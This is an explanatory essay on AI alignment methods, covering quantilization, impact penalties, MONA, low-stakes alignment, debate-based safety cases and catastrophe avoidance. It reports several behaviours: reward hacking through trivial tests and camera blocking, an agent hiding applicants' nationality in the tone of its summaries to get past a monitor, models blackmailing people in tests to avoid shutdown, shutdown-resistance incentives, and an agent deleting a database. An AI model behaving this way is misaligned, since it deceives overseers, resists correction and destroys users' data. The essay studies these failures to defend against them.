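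The theory favours quantilization only if the stated reward can't understate the true reward by more than a fixed amount. Of the three tasks, only pinball met this condition. If the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Kosoy has extended quantilization to Markov decision processes in a way that takes account of the whole course of events. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

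expected reward − η × max over s of [z_π(s)/z_σ(s)]

Here z_π(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with less weight on later steps, and z_σ(s) is the same share for the trusted person. The number η sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the person's behaviour. In the contract example, each decision at most doubles a probability, but the state in which the new supplier has all ten contracts can become 1,024 times as frequent, and the penalty depends on that larger number.

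A program can compute such a policy in a reasonable time if the number of states is finite and the designer knows how the world works and how the person behaves. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Asking the user again after a short time

Kosoy has also proposed a scheme that quantilizes over short periods but tries to avoid the compounding, *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*. The name comes from what Kosoy calls the Hippocratic principle: an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user acted alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. For any time T at which someone might measure the outcome, the principle requires that

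E[max(0, V_user(T) − V_AI(T))] ≤ a small limit

V_user(T) is the expected value of the outcome in one possible world if the user acts alone, and V_AI(T) is the expected value if the AI acts. The outer average covers all the worlds the AI considers possible. The AI can't offset a loss in one world with a gain in another, because gains count as zero in the formula.

An AI that always leaves the decision to the user satisfies the principle but is no help. Kosoy's scheme aims to do better:

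1. The user reports a timeline, which gives the chances of success and failure over time if the user continues alone.
2. The AI predicts what the user might do in the next short period and what timeline the user would then report.
3. It quantilizes over these courses of action, ranked by the chance of eventual success that the user would report at the end of the period.
4. The user reports a new timeline, and the process repeats.

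The AI might raise the reported chance of success without improving the real one, for example by manipulating the user or tampering with the report. Kosoy counts such corruption as a failure of the task. If the user correctly reports a probability ε of failure within the period, the user's behaviour leads to corruption with probability at most ε, and the AI's behaviour does so with probability at most ε/φ.

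The periods have to be short because people use AI for tasks they would probably fail at alone. Suppose a user expects a 90% chance of eventual failure but only a 0.1% chance of failure in the next hour. With φ = 0.1, the chance that the AI corrupts the report in that hour is at most 1%. The same calculation for the whole project gives 900%, which is no limit. If each new report is accurate and still gives a 0.1% risk for the next hour, the total over ten hours is at most 10%. The risks add rather than multiply because each period begins with a report that the AI can probably trust.

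A critic of the proposal objected that quantilizing repeatedly gives much worse bounds than quantilizing the whole interaction once. The critic imagined an AI that wants to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. People would find this frightening, but the AI could rank each small action by how much it advances that goal, and might get there through actions that each seem acceptable.

Kosoy replied that the scheme gives the AI no such goal. In each period, the AI ranks actions by the user's estimate at the end of that period, not by their long-run consequences. The critic accepted this but pointed out that a lot then depends on the user's estimates.

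At the start, the owner acting alone would have a 0.1% chance of moving all ten contracts. After five moves, she would have a 3% chance of moving the other five, and after nine, a 50% chance of moving the last one. If she notices the growing risk, her reported chance of success falls and the assistant has a reason to stop. If she looks only at the savings, that reported chance rises with every move and the assistant moves all ten. The reply is therefore convincing only for dangers that the user can recognise as they build up.

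Kosoy expects that a chess AI could repeatedly find a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach. It would play much better than the user, though worse than an unrestricted program. The critic raised a similar doubt here, suspecting that people misjudge many of the best moves, even ones they approve of. Kosoy answered that users can have good reason to trust a move they can't explain, for example if they know it came from an exhaustive search.

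Kosoy presents the use of quantilization as a proof of concept, not as the best possible design. According to a note in the same discussion, an early version of the explanation wasn't fully right, but the note seems to refer to a reader's summary rather than Kosoy's own text.

### Does a penalty for impact add up?

With an *impact penalty*, the designer subtracts from the reward a measure of how much the agent changes the world compared with a *baseline*, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This doesn't require a model of a trusted person. One measure, *relative reachability*, is based on which states the agent can no longer reach. Another, *attainable utility preservation*, is based on how much the agent's ability to achieve other goals has changed.

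A penalty on the whole plan compares the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, while a penalty on each step compares it with a world in which the agent skipped only that step. An agent might try to escape the per-step penalty by dividing its plan into very small steps, but whether this works depends on the penalty's formula.

Suppose the assistant shifts all of the company's purchases to the new supplier, a change of 100 percentage points. The table shows the total penalty under three made-up formulas that penalize each decision separately.

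| Penalty for each decision | 1 decision of 100 points | 10 decisions of 10 points | 100 decisions of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of points | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The number of points squared, divided by 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Only the points above 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant can get around the second and third formulas by taking small steps, because those formulas give small changes little or no weight. This doesn't work with the first formula, because the sizes of the separate changes always add up to at least the size of the total change.

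A penalty on each step can also be stricter than one on the whole plan. If the assistant shifts all the purchases and then shifts them back, the first formula gives a total of 200. A penalty based only on the final result gives 0, even though the company depended on one supplier in between.

The unit of impact can also cause problems. If the designer measures impact as a multiple of what some mild action does in one step, a shorter step makes the unit smaller. With steps one tenth as long, the same plan has ten times the total penalty.

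### Effects that come later

The calculation for the first formula assumed that nothing more happens once the agent stops acting. But a comparison at the end of each step misses delayed damage, just as the harm rate missed it for the cart's fifth push. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building is never penalized for breaking it, because in the step when the vase lands, it would have broken no matter what the agent did.

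The fix is again to extend the comparison to later steps, here by predicting what would happen after each action if the agent did nothing further. The agent then receives the whole penalty for the action that let the vase go.

This correction has a side effect when the agent could still prevent the harm. Suppose a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but will then run a red light and hit a pedestrian if nobody touches the controls. Arriving earns a reward of 150, and changing whether the pedestrian lives, in either direction, brings a penalty of 100. When penalties are applied at each step, the agent loses 100 for accelerating because of the predicted collision. The collision is then the default outcome, so braking counts as another change and brings another penalty of 100.

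| What the car does after accelerating | Total with a penalty on each step | Total with a penalty on the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drives through the red light | 150 − 100 = 50 | 150 − 100 = 50 |
| Stops, then continues | 150 − 200 = −50 | 150 |

With a penalty on each step, the agent scores better if it kills the pedestrian. Even if the measure excluded improvements, the agent would have no reason to brake, because it has already been penalized for the collision. A penalty on the whole plan works here because it compares the outcome with a world in which the car never moved.

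A penalty on the whole plan can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The designer can prevent this by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is intact, or by restarting the comparison with doing nothing whenever the agent earns a reward.

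Other baselines also have problems. If the designer compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. If the designer compares the world with its present state and counts the agent's own options, being shut down looks like a large impact, so the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. With a suitable task reward, the best of these baselines seems to be the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, but this works only if the designer can say in advance what the agent should leave in place.

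### MONA: approval without later rewards

A check on each step can also fail because ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to the value of earlier actions, even if an overseer scores every step separately. The agent can therefore learn to take an acceptable-looking step now because that step makes a high reward easier to get later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to remove this incentive in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They address *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer wouldn't want. They call it *single-step* if one undesired action is enough to earn the reward, and *multi-step* if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The ten contracts would be multi-step reward hacking if the assistant's reward depended on the final savings.

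Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

whereas MONA maximizes

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The approval r_A is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what follows. Later rewards do not count towards earlier actions, just as if γ were zero, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead in ways the overseer understands and approves of.

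The paper proves that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

### Three tests

The first experiment had two steps. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The agent could therefore make the second step easy by writing correct but trivial tests.

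Suppose, with made-up numbers, that good and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.1, and the code then earns 0.6 with good tests and 1 with trivial ones. Without discounting, the first step is worth 0.7 for good tests and 1.1 for trivial ones under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA, it is worth 0.1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

The experiment's results fit this reasoning. Over ten training runs per method, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agent's code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents received the same scores for their steps. However, Farquhar and colleagues told the model to behave like a bad programmer at first, so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

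In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low ratio of debt to income, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this agent's performance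 fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

This is good evidence that passing later rewards back can produce hidden messages, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide them. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

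The third test was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the run ends when the camera detects the box there. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with MONA didn't learn this trick, while agents that counted rewards further into the future did. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent had to count rewards over more steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some settings gave good performance without the trick.

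In another experiment, on auctions, the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to normal bidding, as they did under MONA, so the experiment showed no difference between the two methods. Together, the tests show that MONA can prevent some multi-step reward hacking in small settings built for the purpose, but not how often such hacking would occur in a realistic task.

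### What the overseer may look at

MONA protects against multi-step hacking only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval for the first step. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. The agent received no reward from later steps, but the approval contained the same information.

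The safest option in the paper is for overseers to predict how they would complete the task themselves and approve an action only if it would help them. This limits the agent to plans that overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Overseers could also use a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score, and raise the approval for the behaviour that overseers want to prevent.

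Restricting the agent to plans that people understand probably lowers its performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. However, if the approval equals the value that an expert would achieve from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state and can do better. Because of the likely loss of performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, and proposed it for more capable systems whose mistakes people might not detect.

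### How long may a step be?

MONA offers no protection within a single step. In the programming test, the agent could write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. That takes only one step, so the agent could learn it under MONA too. An agent could likewise learn to give flattering answers in a conversation.

The designer partly decides what counts as a single step. If the agent had to write the tests and the code in one response, the reward for that response would include the number of tests passed. Trivial tests would then increase the reward immediately, so the agent would learn to write them even under MONA. This would be the same behaviour as before, but it would now count as single-step reward hacking.

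Counting rewards over several short steps has a similar effect to using a longer step. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts rewards over M steps and then adds the overseer's approval. This trains the agent to look about M × δ ahead in real time. In the grid test, a larger M generally improved performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

M has no exact relation to safety, however. The paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also take the first step of a long reward hack because that step happens to be rewarded on its own, and then learn the remaining steps. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from this kind of training, so an agent that already has long-term aims from elsewhere may still pursue them over many steps.

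Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to choose the largest step they can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely below the length the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Shorter steps are probably easier to check for hidden tricks, but the overseer has to judge more of them, and each contributes less to the result. If the assistant moved a company's purchases one percentage point at a time, an overseer would have to decide a hundred times whether a barely noticeable change was a good idea.

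No step is short enough to make an impulse action safe, so the overseer has to recognise the danger before approving it. For other actions, the right step length depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that for strongly superhuman systems, this limit on step length may be severe and its size is uncertain.

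## A system retrained with a delay

An overseer who approves each step has to recognise a dangerous step before the system takes it. A developer could instead let the system act, look at the results and retrain it on its mistakes. The developer must then be able to tolerate every mistake the system makes before the retraining takes effect.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, described a setting in 2021 in which this condition holds. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if any small number of decisions matters very little. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from people. If they try, their developers keep retraining them, and their behaviour changes before anything irreversible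 happens.

Christiano uses this setting to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good training objective. A trained system can fail because its objective was wrong, or because it encounters situations unlike those it was trained on. In a low-stakes setting, a system may do badly in a new situation for a while, but it then learns from the new data, and the total harm done while it adapts is small.

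### The formal version

The system makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if it gives output y at decision t and makes every later decision as its developers would want. Two numbers describe the situation:

- The stake ρ is the largest difference Uₜ(y) − Uₜ(y′) between two possible outputs at any one decision.
- The latency k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, so that data up to decision t can influence decision t + k.

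The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor". This gap is the system's regret. Because it grows with √T, a hundred times as many decisions produce only ten times as much regret, and the average loss per decision approaches zero. Christiano considers the target meaningful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

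### Why retraining would be enough

The argument first divides the total loss among single decisions. Suppose an aligned system would achieve a utility of 100 over three decisions. If the real system makes the first decision and good decisions follow, the expected utility is 97. It is still 97 after the real system's second decision and falls to 92 after its third. The three decisions lose 3, 0 and 5 units, for a total of 8. This is the performance difference lemma again, with the aligned system as the reference policy. The definition of U assumes good later decisions because the separate losses then add up exactly to the regret, and none of them is larger than ρ.

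The developer then trains the system by *stochastic gradient descent*, which moves the system's parameters slightly after each example in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, the method can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest. When the loss is convex and feedback is immediate, a standard theorem limits the regret relative to a fixed system to the order of ρ√T. Christiano works through this case, k = 1, and considers larger k essentially the same.

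The argument also assumes an objective that gives the exact value of Uₜ(y). Nobody has one, since the best decision may depend on facts that come to light years later. Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what its developers can know, rather than in every possible course of events.

The theorem assumes convexity, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. Christiano replies that poor optimisation would also handicap an aligned network, so the fair comparison is with the best network the training method could find. Any workable alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned network is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, and the regret bound requires little else. He calls this argument heuristic and says he would revise it if experiments contradicted it.

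One reader objected that the alternative to deploying a network may be a person or another kind of program, which could do better than any network the method would find. The objection seems right for a developer who hasn't decided whether to deploy the system, because a small regret compared with the best learnable network is only weak evidence that the developer should use a network at all.

### The same system with shorter steps

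Suppose a system runs for 10,000 hours, retraining takes effect after 100 hours, and bad decisions cause a loss of at most 1 unit per hour. The total loss is then at most 10,000 units. The table compares Christiano's target with ρ√(kT), the known rate for learning with delayed feedback, with all constants set to 1. The figures are calculated from the two formulas and are not a published result.

| Time step δ | Decisions T | Latency k | Stake ρ | ρk√T | ρ√(kT) |
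|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 hours | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

With one-hour steps, Christiano's target allows the system to lose everything. With steps of 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, it allows a loss ten times as large as everything at stake, even though only the step size has changed.

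The reason is easy to see if the quantities are written in hours. Let r be the greatest loss per hour, L the retraining lag and H the total running time. Then ρ = rδ, k = L/δ and T = H/δ, so

ρk√T = rL√(H/δ)

ρ√(kT) = r√(LH)

The time step cancels out of the second formula but not the first. Christiano's target is therefore looser than necessary by a factor of √k. This doesn't affect his argument for convex losses, because a system that achieves the better rate also meets the target. But if a developer used ρk√T to decide whether a deployment is low-stakes, the answer could depend on the choice of δ.

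### Where the better rate comes from

*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) credits the rate for a fixed delay to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). It gives the rate as √(T(d₀ + 1)), where d₀ is zero if feedback arrives before the next decision, so d₀ + 1 equals Christiano's k.

The method behind it, as Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe it, uses k copies of a learner that take turns. With one-hour steps and a lag of 100 hours, the first copy makes decisions 1, 101, 201 and so on. By its next turn, each copy has received the feedback on its last decision, so it never experiences a delay. It makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about ρ√(T/k). All the copies together have a regret of

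k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

In the example, 100 copies lose 10 units each. If every learner sees the whole loss function afterwards, no method has a better worst-case rate. An adversary could keep conditions the same for 100 hours and then change them, just as the system has learned to cope with them. There are 100 such blocks of 100 hours, and each works like a single decision with a stake of 100 units. The stake and the number of blocks don't depend on how many decisions the system makes within a block.

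A developer can get the same rate without a hundred copies. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives it for a single learner that uses late feedback as it arrives. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) gives a version with an explicit constant, 4RL√(τT), where τ is the delay, R limits the range of the parameters and L here limits how steeply the loss can change. If RL equals the stake of one decision, this guarantees a loss of at most about 4,000 units out of 10,000 in the example, so the constants that O notation omits can matter as much as the rate.

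Joulani and colleagues show that delay multiplies the regret if an adversary chooses the conditions, but only adds to it if conditions are random and independent of one another. Ignoring logarithms, the regret in the second case would be around ρ(k + √T), or 200 units with one-hour steps. The figure of 1,000 is safer to assume for a deployed AI system, because people react to what the system does and attackers may look for its mistakes. Decisions 36 seconds apart are also unlikely to be independent. In the experiments for *Parallel Online Learning*, delays could quickly degrade learning when successive examples were correlated.

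Real delays also vary, since some mistakes come to light at once and others after months. For convex losses, the regret then depends on the sum of all the delays. If half of the decisions in the example got immediate feedback, the rate would fall from 1,000 to roughly 700. Ryabchenko and colleagues also show that a learner can skip decisions with very long delays. In a system with otherwise immediate feedback, ten decisions whose effects appear only after 5,000 hours could add about 220 units of regret, while skipping them adds at most 10. Skipping adds so little regret only because each decision has low stakes, so this result doesn't justify skipping a decision that could cause a disaster.

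These rates apply when the learner finds out which way to change its parameters. If it sees only a score for what it did, the bound of Ryabchenko and colleagues has another term, T^(3/4) times the square root of the number of parameters. With one-hour steps, 100 parameters make that term as large as the total at stake. Christiano's scheme has more information available, because the developer knows how the parameters determine the probability of each output and lacks only the utility. Still, the bound suggests that delay may not be the main obstacle.

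### A stake that does not shrink

The argument so far assumes that halving the time step halves the damage done in each step, but an impulse action does the same damage at any δ. If one command can destroy 50 units at once, ρ is at least 50, so ρ√(kT) is at least 50,000 for one-hour steps and 5,000,000 for steps of 0.01 hours. Both exceed the 10,000 units at stake, so the bound guarantees nothing. Shorter steps only give the system more opportunities to issue the command before anyone retrains it.

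A series of harmless actions can also lead to a large stake. Suppose a disaster would destroy all 10,000 units, but only after the system has met 100 preconditions, none of which does any harm by itself. The system meets one every 10 hours. After any of the first 99, good later decisions would leave at least one precondition unmet, so under Christiano's definition these actions have no stake. The last action has a stake of 10,000 units, so the setting is not low-stakes.

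Yet the system needs 1,000 hours to meet all the preconditions, ten times the retraining lag. If overseers recognise the pattern before hour 900, when the system meets the 90th precondition, the retraining takes effect in time. A program that meets one precondition every 36 seconds finishes within an hour, long before retraining can take effect. The stake is the same in both cases, but whether a correction is possible depends on the delay tolerance, which ρ doesn't measure.

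Even with a perfect training signal, retraining may not stop the system in the slower case. By definition, the first 99 actions have the same utility as harmless alternatives, so retraining on U doesn't discourage them. The signal is only slightly better if the missing preconditions could come about by accident. Suppose each would do so with probability 0.5. The last action then lowers expected utility by 5,000 units, the one before it by 2,500, and the 90th by only about 5. The 90th action is the latest point at which retraining could still help, so the overseers would have to act on a loss of about 5 units out of 10,000.

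The overseers could instead penalize the system 100 units for each precondition it meets. The penalties add up to the loss from the disaster, and the largest loss at one decision falls to 100 units. But the system would then lose 6,000 units for meeting 60 preconditions and stopping, which harms nobody. That may be acceptable for a list of known preconditions, but the scheme doesn't help with preconditions that the overseers haven't thought of.

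### Counting bad actions in a data centre

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute try to base a whole safety argument on low stakes. They consider an AI agent that does AI research inside an offline data centre. The developers send it a question and let it work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues examine is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing data or drawing false conclusions.

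During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The aim is to keep the share of wrong answers below a small limit ε. The developers continue this training during deployment so that the agent doesn't drift. They must then show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the errors were independent, a run would contain 10 on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about one in five million. But Buhl and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that the agent may coordinate its remaining errors. Two runs with no errors and a third with 30 would still average 10 per run. The developers therefore need a limit on the errors in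 each run, just as the walker's average budget did little to limit a single walk. The resets help by stopping errors from adding up across runs, unless the agent interferes with the resets or different runs coordinate without communicating.

Even with good retraining, an imperfect training signal leaves a permanent loss. Buhl and colleagues add a term for it to Christiano's bound:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

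Here ε′ is the share of errors that remains after training. In the 10,000-hour example, an ε′ of 1% adds 100 units of regret, whatever the size of the time step. At the better rate, running the system a hundred times as long reduces the regret from learning from 10% of everything at stake to 1%, but the regret from the flawed signal stays at 1%.

The sketch doesn't specify what should count as an action in the data centre. If developers count each line of code instead of each file, the agent takes more actions, but sabotage probably needs more of them too, so the argument still holds unless one line is enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues say the argument fails when a few errors can cause great harm, which they expect to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope to apply the same training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They don't consider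 the overall argument strong with current techniques.

### When one event is too many

Christiano described the opposite setting five years before the low-stakes one. *Learning with catastrophes*, which he wrote in 2016 and reposted in 2019, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that a system's developers are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

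The agent works through a series of episodes. Each produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An *oracle*, such as a quality analyst, can judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. The agent can consult the oracle as often as it likes before acting, even about invented transcripts, but has no time to do so while acting. The agent fails if any real episode is catastrophic. Its performance is measured by the probability of failure and the total reward if no failure occurs.

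The two numbers are separate because a rare catastrophe barely changes an average. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe in one episode in a million and gets no reward for that episode. Its average reward falls by at most a millionth, but over a million episodes it has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Retraining afterwards doesn't help, so the retraining lag no longer matters and the agent has to learn everything important before it acts.

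With unlimited computing power, the developer could run the agent before each episode against everything the environment could do, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data, and repeat this until the search found none. Christiano notes that the process must end if the agent is a competent learner. The difficulty is the size of the search. An environment with 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ sequences. If each step were one tenth as long, the same episode would have 200 steps and 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences.

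*Adversarial training* replaces the complete search with an opponent that plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The hope is that if a good opponent can't provoke one, the real world won't either. An agent could defeat this by misbehaving only when it sees something the opponent can't produce, such as the solution to a problem nobody has solved. Christiano has suggested letting the opponent win if it can describe such an input without producing it, though he doesn't think adversarial training is enough by itself.

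The setting assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe no matter what the agent does. The oracle must therefore judge the agent's decisions, just as the driving rules are used to determine who caused a crash. Christiano's conditions already suggest this, since a transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible.

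Under that condition, the last action in the example with 100 preconditions would count as catastrophically bad. But in the case that Plaut and colleagues constructed, where no action had a risk above 0.005%, the oracle may have no such decision to find. The harm then belongs to the low-stakes half of the problem, where a developer can train it away only if the objective counts losses that small.

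*Online Learning 2*, a follow-up on learning where some choices are catastrophic, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but describes them as hard to meet. The agent must start with a roughly correct idea of where the catastrophes lie. It also needs a training phase in which failures do no harm, and a simulation does not provide this if the agent can escape from it.

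### Small losses that nobody understands

Christiano stresses that low stakes don't make a situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. An AI system could still ruin that world gradually, through small harmful steps that people couldn't understand.

In the 10,000-hour example, suppose the system's decisions destroy 0.5 units per hour in a way that its overseers mistake for success. The stake is as low as before and retraining works perfectly, but nobody trains the error away, so the system destroys half of everything at stake. A reader of Christiano's proposal argued more generally that a system that can always retrain no longer has to generalise from old situations to new ones, but its training signal has to be correct in every new situation instead.

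Shah also questioned whether "low stakes" is a good way to divide the problem. He liked that the assumption lets researchers ignore the difference between past and future inputs for now, but he didn't find the subproblem especially clean. He said researchers could equally assume that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano answered that this assumption is unclear whenever a reward function could extend to new situations in several reasonable ways. He preferred an assumption about the problem, which a researcher can't satisfy just by declaring that the system has good intentions.

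Shah accepted much of this. In his revised opinion, assuming low stakes has the advantage of being an assumption about the environment, which is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI. Christiano had told him that a developer whose algorithm creates high stakes has to deal with them, because the assumption covers only the original problem. But Christiano conceded that U depends partly on how the developer trains the system, so a developer could still exploit the assumption to some extent. Another reader wondered whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice.

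### Is the low-stakes problem solved?

A later reviewer of Christiano's proposal believes that researchers can now consider low-stakes alignment solved, and that finding a good objective is therefore mostly solved too. The reviewer doesn't expect a formal proof, and relies instead on the observations that existing techniques have worked better than expected and that many accounts of AI risk now depend more on abrupt, irreversible events. The second observation is weak evidence, since people may have turned to sudden disasters because they seem worse, rather than because slow ones seem solved.

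The first has some support. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic reports that the company's models became much better behaved between May and November 2025. His main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added fairly simple training data aimed at such behaviour, its rate fell to essentially zero and stayed there. This is an example of the low-stakes process, in which developers find a fault and retrain the model to remove it.

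Leike calls the audit very imperfect, and models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic estimated that this effect was small compared with the improvement. A more serious limit is that people could still read and understand what the models produced, which made this alignment "on easy mode". His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers but made little progress.

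*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by another Anthropic researcher, makes the same distinction. A developer who can check a transcript knows whether the behaviour was bad and can keep retraining until it stops. When a system is smarter than its overseers, the developer no longer knows this, and the essay argues that models up to late 2025 had not yet tested that situation. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog likewise separates failures that have public benchmarks from tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* agrees that the hardest problem has not been tackled, but it quotes the same remark about easy mode, so it adds little independent evidence.

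The reviewer's claim therefore seems plausible for faults that people can recognise and much too strong for the rest. Christiano posed the low-stakes problem to study objectives for decisions that people find hard to judge, and success on decisions they can judge easily does not settle how to do that. No one in this debate has measured the quantity in his definition, which is a deployed system's regret compared with an aligned one. A developer would also have to show that a deployment is low-stakes, which is doubtful for any tool that can erase a disk with one command.

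## A software agent with a delete command

A language model writes everything one token at a time, including a command that erases a disk. A *token* is a word or part of a word, and the model chooses each one based on all the text before it. For an agent built on such a model, "a single action" can mean anything from one token to a whole day's work.

### Token, reply, command or task

These agents work in a loop. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) calls the software around the model the *harness*. The harness finds the tool call in the model's text, executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. A tool call might run a command on the user's computer or send a request to another company's server.

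The table shows how many actions there were in one real deletion, in which an agent asked a cloud provider to delete a database. The token count is an estimate based on the length of the request, because models divide text into tokens differently.

| Unit | What the agent chooses | Actions in the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The next word or part of a word | About 100 |
| Reply | Everything the model writes before the harness or a person responds | 1 |
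| Command | One tool call | 1 |
| Task | Everything from the user's request to the final report | Part of 1 |

If each token counts as an action, the last token of the delete command is the fatal one. The harness runs only complete calls, so until then the model could prevent the deletion by leaving the call unfinished. The car's crash also has one fatal step late in a long series, but the driver could see the obstacle get closer after each step. Nothing outside the model changes while it writes a command, so a model that treats a live database as a test copy at the first token receives no new information by the hundredth that could correct the error.

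### Where researchers put the limit

*Safe RLHF* (2023) puts the limit on whole replies. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between replies, by adding a second score for harm. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is the prompt, y is the whole reply, r is the reply's helpfulness score, c is its harm score, and d is the limit. This is the same kind of average budget as the walker's, with each whole reply counted as one action.

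*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a reply as safe if its harm score is zero or less. Scores can be negative, so harmless replies can offset a harmful one in an average. If 999 harmless replies score −1 each and one reply that deletes a database scores 100, the average is about −0.9, well below a limit of zero.

Later versions change how training enforces the limit. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the trained model meets its limit, but the limit still applies to an average, not to each reply.

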